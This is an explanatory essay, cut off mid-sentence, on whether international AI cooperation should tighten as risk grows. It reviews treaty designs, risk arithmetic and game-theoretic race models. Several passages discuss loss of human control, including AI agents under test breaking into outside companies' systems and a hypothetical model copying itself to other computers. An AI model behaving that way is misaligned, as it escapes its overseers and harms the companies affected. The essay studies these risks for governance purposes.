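# Should greater AI risk bring closer international cooperation?

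## What the claim says and what its terms mean

A small number of companies in a few countries build artificial intelligence (AI), and people almost everywhere use it. Governments regulate it mainly through their own laws, but they have also begun to address its dangers together. In 2023 the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged significant risks from AI and a need to collaborate on them. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the technology for all member states. Researchers have proposed much stronger measures, including treaties that would limit or forbid the most dangerous systems.

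Many of these proposals rest on the claim that the more dangerous an AI system is, the more closely states should cooperate over it. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, include it among the principles of their proposed treaty, writing that the extent of cooperation "should be proportionate to the scale of the global challenges involved".

### Should, do and can

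People who discuss this claim often switch between three statements. The first is that states should cooperate more closely as the risk rises, which is a judgement about what is wise or right. The second is that they do, which describes their behaviour and could be false even if the judgement is sound. The third is that they can, which depends partly on whether one government can find out what another is doing.

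A claim about what states should do needs different evidence from a claim about what they do. Cass-Beggs and colleagues argue that states should cooperate because some AI risks cross borders, so a government may be unable to protect its own citizens without help from other governments. Counting existing treaties would neither support nor refute this argument.

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation with its headquarters in Beijing, assessed 24 countries on public information up to the end of August 2026. It reported in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) that more than half had fairly stable arrangements for taking part in international mechanisms on AI, but fewer than 30% had such arrangements for notifying other countries of risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises. This count is evidence of what states do, but only at one point in time. Showing that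 cooperation follows risk would require the same measurement at different levels of risk.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is fairly optimistic about whether cooperation is feasible. It argues that a race between states to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that performs as well as people on most or all mental tasks) amplifies the system's dangers, while cooperation reduces both those dangers and the chance that a rival gains a decisive advantage. The paper concludes that cooperation and international regulation are "far from unrealistic" if the leading nations come to understand this. That conclusion depends heavily on whether they do, and on whether they can keep an agreement they want. Two governments may both prefer a limit but have no way to check that the other side observes it.

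The one firm link between the statements is that telling states to adopt a measure is pointless if they cannot carry it out, though it may make sense to tell them to develop the means they lack.

### Frontier models and the two dangers at the centre of the debate

Most of the debate concerns frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time. The World Internet Conference deliberately sets no threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it. It also includes agents built on these models, which are systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention.

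METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tracks progress by giving models tasks that people have also done and recording how long each task took the people. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports from METR's November 2026 update that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. In July, the UN panel had put the doubling time at four to seven months, according to The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026).

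These gains are uneven. Developers can train models much more easily on work whose results a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, than on work that takes judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None met the group's standard for its employees, not even the two models that lead its general index of capability. METR (2026) evaluated another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and saw a substantial step beyond the earlier Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, but thought it unlikely, with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development.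 In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that the abilities that matter for speeding up AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow, which complicates any attempt to make policy follow risk.

Two dangers dominate the argument about what states should do together. One is misuse for mass harm, in which a person, group or government deliberately uses a model to cause harm such as engineering a pathogen or disabling power grids. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

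The other danger is loss of human control, which sources define differently. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for AI systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) sets a lower bar, requiring only that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. A failure that people manage to halt might therefore count under the UN panel's definition but not under Bengio and colleagues'. Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, but that was before AI agents under test broke into outside companies' systems in the summer of 2026. The UN panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not take the uncertainty as a sign that the systems will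 stay controllable.

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs that panel, mentioned both dangers in a July 2026 statement. He said science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable systems will not cause a catastrophe, either by themselves or when used by people who mean harm (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

Neither danger causes most of the harm people suffer from AI today. The World Internet Conference finds that the most pressing problems are fraud and other crime, false information, and failures of critical systems such as finance and health care. Its evidence on catastrophe comes mainly from tests of models' capabilities and from expert judgement. Whether governments should still give catastrophe more of their attention depends on how one measures risk.

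### Likelihood times severity

The level of risk is how likely a harm is, multiplied by how severe it would be. Cass-Beggs and colleagues use this definition, while Bengio and colleagues refer more loosely to a "combination" of probability and severity.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that fraudsters using cloned voices are certain to steal $50 million next year. The probability is 1, so the level of risk is $50 million. Suppose also that there is a chance of 1 in 10,000 that someone uses a model next year to start an epidemic that does $2 trillion of damage. Then

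0.0001 × $2,000,000,000,000 = $200,000,000,

which is four times the figure for the fraud, even though almost everyone would expect to see the fraud and never the epidemic. The probability in the example is not outlandish as a standard for dangerous technology. Cass-Beggs and colleagues mention that nuclear plants must typically keep the chance of severe damage to the reactor core below 1 in 10,000 a year.

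The ranking depends on that small probability, however. If it is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss from the epidemic is $20 million, less than half that from the fraud. There is no series of past AI-made epidemics to show which estimate is more accurate. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* says that governments need scientific evidence to act well, but may miss their chance if they wait until it is conclusive. In practice, then, a rule that cooperation should follow the level of risk ties cooperation to someone's estimate of that risk.

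Multiplying likelihood by severity also treats a certain loss of $200 million and a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $2 trillion as equally bad, even though a country can absorb the smaller loss and might never recover from the larger. The World Internet Conference avoids a single number by rating the possible consequences of a harm by their reach, duration and reversibility, and separately rating urgency by the harm already occurring, the speed at which it spreads and the time left to intervene. The product of likelihood and severity is still useful for a first ranking of risks, as long as its users remember that it omits these factors.

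### Why reach needs its own measure

Geographical reach matters more for international cooperation than anything else the product leaves out. Cass-Beggs and colleagues plot AI risks on a chart with one axis for severity, from harms people can easily adapt to up to death or irrecoverable damage, and another for reach, from effects on individuals to effects on the whole world. The chart includes deaths caused by self-driving vehicles.

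Such a crash does the most severe harm possible to its victim, but the damage may be limited to one road. That country's authorities can investigate, order the manufacturer to fix the software, and keep the cars off the streets until it does.

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. If the weights of a model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen leaked onto the internet, the government of the country where the leak occurred could punish those responsible but could not delete the copies abroad. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it without monitoring. They are describing models that developers release on purpose, but the same applies to stolen weights.

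A cross-border risk is one whose harm falls partly on people outside the country where someone builds or uses the AI system. This narrows the claim considerably, because the size of a danger can be a reason for states to bind one another only if the danger crosses borders. A grave danger confined to one country is a reason for strict national law, and perhaps for asking other governments how they handle it, but not for a treaty.

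Digital technology does not make every harm global, either. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) cites figures from the EU's cybersecurity agency, which counted 11,079 attack incidents in the year to June 2024. Of these, 322, or about 3%, affected more than one member state. The count covers cyberattacks in general and is weak evidence of what a much more capable AI system might do, but it is a reason to check whether a harm would cross borders rather than assume it would.

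A harm can also stay inside one country while its cause lies partly abroad. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that institutions may favour stronger safeguards but not adopt them for fear of losing ground to others that move faster. If a country's developers cut corners because a foreign rival is close behind, a resulting accident at home has a partly foreign cause, which national law alone may not remove.

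### Levels of cooperation

Cooperation here means that states accept some burden or limit for their joint benefit. Coordination is a looser term, meaning that states align what they do, whether or not this burdens them much. Two governments that adopt the same form for reporting accidents are coordinating. If each also gives up a profitable line of research on condition that the other does, they are cooperating. Writers often use the words interchangeably, which makes it easy to cite the success of coordination that demanded little as proof that states will accept demanding limits. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* stresses that coordination does not require identical regulation everywhere, only attention to the gaps between national rules.

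The level of cooperation is how much states bind themselves. From the loosest to the tightest, the main forms are these:

1. Exchanging information. Governments pool what they know about the technology. More than 30 countries and intergovernmental organisations, for instance, nominated experts to advise on the *International AI Safety Report*.
2. Warning of incidents. A government tells others promptly that criminals have found a way round a model's safeguards. The World Internet Conference's 2025 study takes as one precedent the international scale for rating nuclear events, which lets countries describe the gravity of an accident in the same terms.
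3. Common tests and standards. Public institutes in several countries run the same safety test on the same model and compare the results.
4. Recognising each other's checks. A regulator accepts another country's safety certificate and lets the model in without repeating the test. Agreement on method is not enough for this; the regulator has to trust a foreign institution to apply the method honestly.
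5. Binding limits with verification. States promise not to train models beyond an agreed point and admit inspectors to their data centres. Verification means checking that the parties do what they promised.
6. Joint development or prohibition. States build a dangerous system only in a laboratory they run together, or agree that nobody may build it. The four-tier treaty that Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose keeps these measures for its two highest tiers of risk.

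The order is by how much states restrict their own freedom to act, but greater restrictions are not always harder to accept. Warning others of an incident can mean admitting that a national company has lost control of its product. States may give up little by agreeing to a ban if no one yet knows how to build what it forbids. The World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries partly illustrates this. About a quarter had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, roughly the same share as for mutual recognition of certificates.

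Cooperation also varies in how many states join, and which states matter depends on the measure. A limit on training frontier models needs the few countries with enough computing power and expertise to train one, and could work for a time even if most other countries didn't join. Keeping a leaked model off public servers requires every country to take part, because a single country that tolerates copies can supply everyone else.

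Cooperation also varies in speed, which may be the hardest part to get right for AI. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double ten times during three years of treaty negotiation, growing about a thousandfold. If they doubled every seven months, the slowest rate in the UN panel's range, they would still grow about 35-fold. The trend may break, and a longer time horizon is not the same as a greater danger. But a government can send a warning in an afternoon, whereas limits with inspectors need a text, ratification and a working inspectorate, so states must start on the tightest forms of cooperation furthest ahead of the danger.

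## The argument, and the treaties designed around it

States need to prepare the tightest forms of cooperation early only if a growing danger really calls for them. Most treaty proposals give part of the argument that it does. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review the designs that have appeared since 2023 and add one of their own. Their reasons, combined with those of Cass-Beggs and colleagues, come to four premises:

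1. Some of the harm from dangerous AI crosses borders.
2. No state can fully protect its own people from that harm alone.
3. States acting separately do less to prevent it than would be best for all of them.
4. The loss from doing too little grows with the level of risk.

The conclusion is that states should cooperate more closely as AI becomes more dangerous.

### Testing the premises

The premise about borders holds if only some harms cross them, and the example of leaked weights has already shown that some would. Harm could also spread, less dramatically, through shared suppliers. The World Internet Conference cites a 2025 finding by the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, that generative AI depends on a few suppliers of chips, cloud services and trained models. One supplier's failure could therefore disrupt several banks at once, even in different countries.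 But Scholefield and colleagues overreach in writing that AI-related harms in general "cannot be contained within jurisdictional boundaries", since many can be.

Some states can do more than others to protect their people alone, but all of them depend on defence keeping up with attack. The United States could reduce much of the danger for a while by regulating companies on its own soil, which a country without frontier developers cannot do. Any government can harden its power grid, stock vaccines and require companies that synthesise DNA to refuse orders for known pathogens. If such defences worked well enough, foreign models would matter much less. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think they will not, because attackers have a strong advantage in both bioterrorism and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They criticise opponents of regulation who believe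 that AI favours the defender. Scholefield and colleagues argue that states also need each other for a more practical reason, which is that the supply chain for AI hardware is global, so one government will struggle to check what others are building.

Suppose a safeguard would cost a country $30 billion and reduce expected losses worldwide by $100 billion, including $20 billion at home. A government that counts only losses at home will decline, even though the world would gain a net $70 billion. If governments acting separately all reason this way, they go without safeguards that all of them would prefer to have. Competition can make this worse. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the physicist Arthur Compton, asked what chance of igniting the atmosphere would be acceptable in the first atomic test, set the limit at three in a million. They fear that officials in an AI race would accept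 a more than 10% risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival.

Too little is not nothing, however. The EU, China and South Korea have all adopted rules on AI without waiting for a treaty.

The same example shows how the fourth premise can fail. If the danger doubles, the safeguard is worth $200 billion to the world and $40 billion at home. The government then pays the $30 billion out of self-interest, and the loss from acting separately disappears. With a single indivisible safeguard, the loss grows with the risk only until some country finds it worth acting alone.

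Most precautions come in degrees, though, such as more testers or longer trials. Let *x* be the amount of precaution a country takes, *B* the worldwide benefit of each unit, and *s* the share of that benefit that stays at home. Let the cost be *x*²/2, so that each further unit costs more than the last. A government that counts only its own share chooses *x* = *sB*, while the best amount for the world is *x* = *B*. The loss from the shortfall is

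½(1 − *s*)²*B*².

If the danger doubles and *B* doubles with it, the loss quadruples. The government does more but falls further short of what would be best. The premise is therefore sound for precautions that a country can increase gradually, but unreliable for single large ones.

Even where all four premises hold, they show only that states have more to gain from cooperating. States may not need to bind themselves more tightly, because some grave dangers can be addressed with little more than one country's money and a published result.

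### Why the kind of danger matters

Protection from a cross-border risk is a global public good, meaning countries benefit from it whether or not they contribute to it. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways that separate contributions to a public good can combine. Scott Barrett, another economist, applied similar distinctions to international problems in *Why Cooperate?* (2007).

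Sometimes total protection is the sum of the efforts of all *n* countries, *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ. Barrett's example is climate change, where a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. The chance that some developer loses control of a powerful system can work in much the same way. If three developers each run a 1% risk a year, the total risk is just under 3%, and halving the risk at any one of them lowers the total to about 2.5%.

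For other goods, the smallest effort decides the result, so protection equals min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ). Smallpox remained a threat to everyone until the last country had eliminated it. Keeping a leaked model off public servers is also a weakest-link problem, because one country that allows it to be hosted can defeat the effort. The World Internet Conference calls this the "barrel effect", after a barrel that holds water only up to its shortest stave.

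Protection can also depend only on the largest single effort, max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), which makes it a best-shot good. For example, one country that could deflect an asteroid would protect all the others. A reliable method for controlling advanced AI would be a best-shot good if the country that found it published it, although developers elsewhere would still have to use it.

A growing danger affects these problems differently. A best-shot good may need less cooperation as the stakes rise, because one rich country will eventually pay for it alone, as with the $30 billion safeguard. Where countries' efforts add up, each is tempted to leave the work to others, and binding commitments can help most. For a weakest-link good, the outcome may depend on a country that lacks the means to do its part, and stricter duties would not provide them. According to the World Internet Conference, core computing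 equipment costs African countries 10 to 30 times as much, relative to income per head, as it costs developed ones. It also cites a UN count showing that 118 of the 193 member states took part in none of seven major initiatives on AI governance. Money and technical help might do more for a weakest-link problem than further limits on the leading countries.

The category can also change while the total risk stays the same. If one developer runs a 10% risk of losing control and two others run 0.1% each, the total is just over 10%, and the two careful developers can do almost nothing to lower it. States would then do better to focus on the reckless developer than to ask all three for equal cuts in risk.

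Barrett also considers goods that states provide by refraining from something, such as testing nuclear weapons. A ban on building a certain kind of AI is a good of this kind, and more states will have to hold back if computing gets cheaper.

### The four tiers of the CIGI proposal

The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian research institute, published the proposal by Cass-Beggs and colleagues in 2024. It has two stages. States would first sign a framework convention, a treaty that sets out aims and principles and leaves detailed duties to later agreements called protocols. An early protocol would cover catastrophic risks.

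Proportionality works in both directions in this design. Joint action must be strong enough to achieve its purpose, and must otherwise intrude as little as possible on state sovereignty. The protocol applies this to individual AI systems by sorting them according to their risk to global public safety:

| Tier | Assessed risk | What states would do together |
|---|---|---|
| One | Negligible | Impose no common restrictions; each state may regulate as it likes |
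| Two | Manageable | Require licences, which national authorities could issue under common global standards |
| Three | Tolerable | Allow development and use only in an international joint laboratory |
| Four | Unacceptable | Prohibit development until adequate safety and control methods exist |

A political council would decide how much risk to tolerate, and a scientific commission would estimate how much risk a system poses. An agency would set the licensing standards and monitor compliance.

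Suppose a company plans a model for biological research called Lark. An early version gives users no more information than a textbook, so it falls in tier one. The full version is more capable, and the commission has to estimate the yearly chance that someone uses it to start an epidemic. The numbers below are invented.

Say that 1,000 people a year would try. Without Lark each has a 1 in 10 million chance of success, and with it 1 in a million, so Lark adds 0.0000009 per person. The added risk is

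1,000 × 0.0000009 = 0.0009,

or about 1 in 1,100 a year. Safeguards that stop 95% of attempts would reduce it to about 1 in 22,000. But there is also a 10% chance that thieves steal the weights and strip out the safeguards, which gives

(0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1) × 0.0009 ≈ 0.00013,

or about 1 in 7,700.

Cass-Beggs and colleagues attach no numbers to their tiers, but suggest that states look at the limits other industries observe, such as the 1 in 10,000 a year for nuclear plants. If the council made that the upper limit of tier two, Lark's risk would be slightly too high, and it could be built only in the joint laboratory. If the company then improved its security enough to cut the chance of theft to 1%, the risk would fall to about 1 in 19,000 and Lark would qualify for a licence, with its scientific ability unchanged.

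Suppose the experts cannot agree whether Lark raises a novice's chance of success to 1 in a million or to 1 in 100,000. Where the science is unsettled, the proposal favours using the most cautious estimates in a reasonable range. Using 1 in 100,000 puts the risk at about 1 in 1,700, and Lark goes back to tier three. Expert uncertainty can therefore move a model up a tier, which at least gives its developer a reason to pay for better measurement.

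The novice's chance of success is much easier to measure than some of the other inputs, because researchers can test it by experiment. Scholefield and colleagues describe a randomised trial, suggested by the researcher Luca Righetti, of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Righetti also points out that ordinary tests are better evidence of safety than of danger. A model that cannot answer questions about biology is probably safe in that respect, but one that answers them well may still be useless to a novice in a laboratory. The number of would-be attackers and the chance of theft are harder to estimate, because they depend on people who hide their intentions.

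The calculation does not apply to loss of control. If Lark's successor could do its own research and copy itself to other computers, there would be no number of attempts to multiply and no record of past failures. Cass-Beggs and colleagues expect that even the joint laboratory would hold back from training the most powerful models in such conditions.

The commission must also classify a system before it is finished and can be tested, because tiers three and four restrict development. It would have to predict the risk from features such as the amount of computing power in the training plan. Cass-Beggs and colleagues concede that methods for assessing a system's risk are in their infancy. Two years later, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the product of a workshop on the field's technical foundations, still listed gaps in these methods.

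The design also requires more preparation than its tiers suggest. If AI advanced slowly and control methods improved, nearly all systems would need only national rules and a few common standards. If it advanced quickly without better control methods, states would have to deny computing power to anyone outside the licensing system. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want the institutions ready for the worse case from the start, so states would pay for the inspectors, the laboratory and the monitoring before they knew whether they needed them.

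### A treaty with a threshold, and a scale without levels

Scholefield and colleagues published their conditional AI safety treaty in March 2025. It replaces the tiers with a single threshold for the computing power used in training, and would demand nothing of models below it. For models above the threshold, public AI safety institutes would test the model at intervals during development, and accredited auditors would examine the developer's security and management. The treaty is conditional in that states would have to make sure development paused only if the institutes judged the risk unacceptable.

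Computing power is a convenient measure because inspectors can detect and count it, and models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. Yet the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set their lowest threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the basic calculations of training), a ten-thousandfold range. Better training methods also let developers reach the same ability with less computing, so increasingly dangerous models can stay under a fixed threshold. Heim and Koessler, whom they cite, suggest revising such thresholds as often as every couple of months. Scholefield and colleagues would have the safety institutes set and revise the threshold. This is quicker than amending a treaty, but states must agree in advance to a limit that officials will set later.

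The treaty also has no exemption for an international laboratory. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want such a laboratory because competing companies and countries may cut corners, and a joint project would remove the competition. That helps if haste is the main source of danger, but if nobody knows how to control the system, a joint laboratory would be as unable to control it as a company. In that case, Scholefield and colleagues are right to hold the laboratory to the same tests.

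Those tests cannot certify that a model is safe, as the UK's AI Security Institute has said of its own evaluations, so it matters who bears the burden of proof. Weak tests will let dangerous models through if regulators must show that a model is dangerous, and will stop harmless ones if developers must show that a model is safe. The conditional treaty leans towards putting the burden on developers, since the institutes must be "convinced" that the risk is acceptable and may demand a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk stays below a set level.

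A November 2025 study by the World Internet Conference proposes instead that states agree on common categories and grades of AI risk. It cites as a precedent the international scale for nuclear events, which has seven levels, each roughly ten times as severe as the one below, with the Chernobyl and Fukushima accidents at the top. The study does not work out levels for AI, but it describes how a higher grade would change who talks to whom. Experts would handle routine risks, specialised international organisations would join them on risks to particular sectors, and heads of government could meet over risks that threaten whole systems.

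This would require far less of states than a licence or a ban, and could start sooner. But the nuclear scale rates events after they happen, and a treaty meant to prevent catastrophe has to grade dangers in advance. Chernobyl's level 7 rating does not show how likely another reactor is to fail. A similar scale for AI would help governments compare incidents, but it would not do the forecasting that Lark required.

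Even rating incidents is difficult, because many small failures can have one cause. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that EU financial-sector rules add together related incidents with the same root cause, and international aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses. People using a scale that rated each AI failure separately could record a hundred minor incidents without noticing that the same flaw caused them all.

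By November 2026 the World Internet Conference had moved away from a single scale. Its newer report matches the response to the type of problem, with rapid containment for harms that spread fast but stay local, long-term monitoring for those that build up slowly, and testing before release for those that are urgent, widespread and hard to reverse. This approach fits the differences between public goods better than a single scale, but it has no numerical thresholds, which leaves governments more room to disagree about which response a given model requires.

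### What a design on paper can settle

Designs like these can expose gaps before a crisis does. Working through Lark shows that a tier system must measure security as well as ability, and that a ban on development must rely on a forecast instead of a test. Readers can also check whether a treaty's duties cover the danger it names. For instance, a limit on large training runs does nothing about a model whose weights are already public.

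The criteria need testing to show whether they would catch real dangers, and little has been done. *Designing escalation criteria* reports that no earlier work had tested such criteria against real incidents. Cass-Beggs and colleagues recommend testing their measures against difficult scenarios. They also list unsolved problems, including how to persuade states to join institutions that would limit their own investment in AI, and how to verify that members comply.

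A draft treaty is not evidence that governments would sign it or comply with it. Scholefield and colleagues suspect that the public and policymakers may respond only to concrete harm, so they want companies to report incidents. If they are right, governments will cooperate in response to harm rather than risk, and a treaty whose duties depend on forecasts would gain support only after the forecasts had come true.

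### Winning the race, or deterring it

Other strategists draw the opposite conclusion from the same dangers. They reason that if a rival may build a decisive system in secret, the safest course is to build it first. They also argue that a country well ahead could take time to work on safety, while one that kept to an agreement its rival was breaking would end up with neither safety nor influence. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, has proposed a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks). Hendrycks and colleagues, who reject this position, cite the proposal as an example of it.

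They reply that a rival would act to stop the project. Satellites could see the facility, missiles or hackers could disable it, and a government that expected to be dominated, or feared that the builders would lose control, would have strong reason to attack. Winning might not bring safety either, because a system that escapes control threatens the country that built it along with everyone else. The lead-first position treats safety as a best-shot good, which one capable country can supply to all. That may be true of a control method, but the chance of an accident adds up across developers, and a country that rushes raises that chance at home while giving rivals a reason to hurry.

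Hendrycks and colleagues are just as critical of an agreed pause. They argue that armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it, such as hacking, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They propose deterrence instead, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that sees a rival trying to dominate through AI would sabotage the project. It might begin with spying and covert interference in training, move on to open cyberattacks, and in the extreme bomb data centres. Knowing this, no state would make the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is already the default situation between the leading powers, and that it needs no long treaty negotiation.

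Deterrence by sabotage would still need a good deal of agreement. To keep the threat stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear which acts would provoke which responses, formally agree not to fortify their data centres, and accept inspections that distinguish a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary commercial service. They model these arrangements on the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles and the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed flights over other members' territory. Binding limits with verification are among the tightest levels of cooperation, though here the threat of sabotage would enforce them instead of a court.

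Hendrycks and colleagues' objection to a pause also applies to their own plan, because deterrence works only if states can detect a secret project. They think states can, since a single flaw in a phone or an office messaging program would be enough to spy on most AI companies. But if spying is that easy, it could also expose a state that was breaking a treaty. The objection would then be only about enforcement, and there are ways to enforce a treaty other than sabotage. Scholefield and colleagues describe a plan by Trager and others under which states that met international standards would restrict trade in AI products with those that did not. They also cite a study by Hoffman and others which found that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and include means of enforcement.

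*Against racing to AGI* argues that deterrence is better than a race because each side slows the other down, and that it would deserve particular attention if a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage seemed close. But the paper also argues that sabotage would probably delay AI, not permanently stop it, and warns of military escalation. If developers learned to protect their projects from hackers and saboteurs, rivals could threaten them only with a missile strike. Better security would then make the standoff more dangerous, even though it also protects a model like Lark from theft.

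## What models of AI races say about rising risk

Deterrence, treaties and plans to win the race outright all rest on assumptions about how competing developers will act as the danger grows. Game theorists have studied this behavior with simple models of AI races. The developers in these models care only about their own earnings, so they show restraint only when it benefits them. The results partly contradict the claim that cooperation should tighten as risk rises. In two of the models, developers need outside rules most when risk is moderate, and they may restrain themselves when it is very high.

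### Three zones in a short race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of developers who compete in pairs for a prize *B*, such as market dominance. A careful developer pays for safety checks and needs *W* rounds to finish. A careless one skips the checks, moves *s* times as fast and needs only *W*/*s* rounds. The first to finish takes the whole prize, and two that finish together split it. A developer that is careless throughout has a probability *p* of a disaster that destroys its earnings. Developers tend to copy whichever behaviour has earned more per round.

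In a short race, the prize is so large that the smaller sums developers earn along the way hardly matter. Two careful developers each earn *B*/2*W* per round. Two careless ones finish sooner, which raises this to *sB*/2*W*, but they keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. Developers as a group therefore do better if everyone is careful when

*B*/2*W* > (1 − *p*) × *sB*/2*W*, which simplifies to *p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

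That is the best outcome for the group, but it may not be the one that competition produces. A careless developer that meets a careful one wins the whole prize, worth (1 − *p*) × *sB*/*W* per round, and leaves its rival with almost nothing. If a developer is equally likely to meet either kind, being careful pays better only when

*B*/2*W* + 0 > (1 − *p*) × (*sB*/*W* + *sB*/2*W*), which simplifies to *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

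If skipping the checks makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two boundaries are 0.33 and 0.78. Suppose the prize is $100 billion and careful work takes 100 rounds. Average earnings per round, in billions of dollars, are then:

| Probability of disaster | Both careful | Both careless | Careless against careful | Careful against careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 |
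| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0 |

At a probability of 0.2, all developers are careless, and a rule forcing them to be careful would cut their average earnings from $0.60 billion to $0.50 billion. At 0.6, they are still careless but earn only $0.30 billion on average, so an outside rule would help them all by raising that to $0.50 billion. At 0.9, carelessness pays so badly that most developers give it up, and a rule does little more than speed up the change.

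The gain from a rule therefore grows with risk, from zero at a probability of 0.33 to about $0.33 billion a round just below 0.78, and largely disappears above that.

The kind of help developers need also changes within the middle zone. At a risk of 0.6, a developer that knows its rival is careful still gains by cheating, which brings in $0.60 billion instead of $0.50 billion, so an agreement needs penalties. At 0.7, cheating would bring in only $0.45 billion, so a developer would stay careful if it could be sure that its rival was careful too, and reliable verification might be enough. The threshold between these two cases is 1 − 1/(2*s*), or 0.67 in this example.

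More competitors make the problem worse. With five teams in each race, Han and colleagues find that the middle zone runs from 0.33 to 0.94, because one careless team can take the prize from four careful ones. Frontier AI has at least five serious developers, so the two-player boundary of 0.78 probably understates how high the risk must be before developers restrain themselves.

The length of the race also matters. If the prize is very far off, developers live on what they earn each round and may be more careful than is good for them. With Han and colleagues' values for a round (a market worth 4, safety checks costing 1 and no chance of detection), developers who start out careful and then copy their rival can prevail over careless ones once the probability of disaster passes 0.25. The group would earn more, however, by taking the risk until that probability reaches 0.5. Under the model, risk-taking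 should therefore be encouraged between those two figures. A government would have to know how close the prize was to decide whether to restrain developers or encourage them to take risks.

### Sanctions, rewards and commitments

A follow-up paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020), adds penalties. A careful developer can slow down a careless rival, for instance by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to share research with it, but this also slows the careful developer. A penalty strong enough to stop the rival altogether can remove the whole middle zone, even when the careful developer has to stop as well.

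But the same penalties over-regulate when risk is low. If they do little harm to whoever imposes them and a lot to their target, careful developers drive out careless ones even where the whole group would earn more by going faster. Rewards that speed up careful developers do not have this drawback. They are usually weaker in the middle zone, though, and work well there only if the recipient gains much more speed than the giver loses. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and penalties once it is clear that the danger is high.

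Sanctions can also apply only to developers that have promised to be careful. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) reports that this greatly reduces carelessness in the middle zone without suppressing useful risk-taking below it. A treaty that penalises only its own members works in a similar way.

Regulators may not need to reach every developer, either. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models a network in which a few developers compete with very many others and most compete with only a few. Developers are careless much less often than when everyone competes with everyone, and influencing a well-connected minority can shift the rest. But the simulations have between 100 and 1,024 developers, so it is doubtful that the result applies to a frontier where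 a handful of companies all compete directly.

### When rivals can slow down together

Developers in these models choose between two fixed ways of working, but real companies can change speed at any time and respond when a rival does. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms with that freedom. Each picks a speed from 0 to 1, and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as neither firm's capability is above the threshold. Once the leading firm passes it, both firms face a hazard, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

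Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. In the model, firms at the threshold either pace, advancing at speed *g*, or race, advancing at speed 1.

A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. If the two are tied and both race, their profits grow at rate α − β. If both pace, profits grow more slowly, at *g*(α − β), but there is no risk. Let *r* be the rate at which firms discount future profits, and suppose the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ. For each dollar of current profit, the future is then worth

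1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) if both pace, and

1/(*r* + λ − (α − β)) if both race.

Comparing the two shows that both firms do at least as well by pacing when

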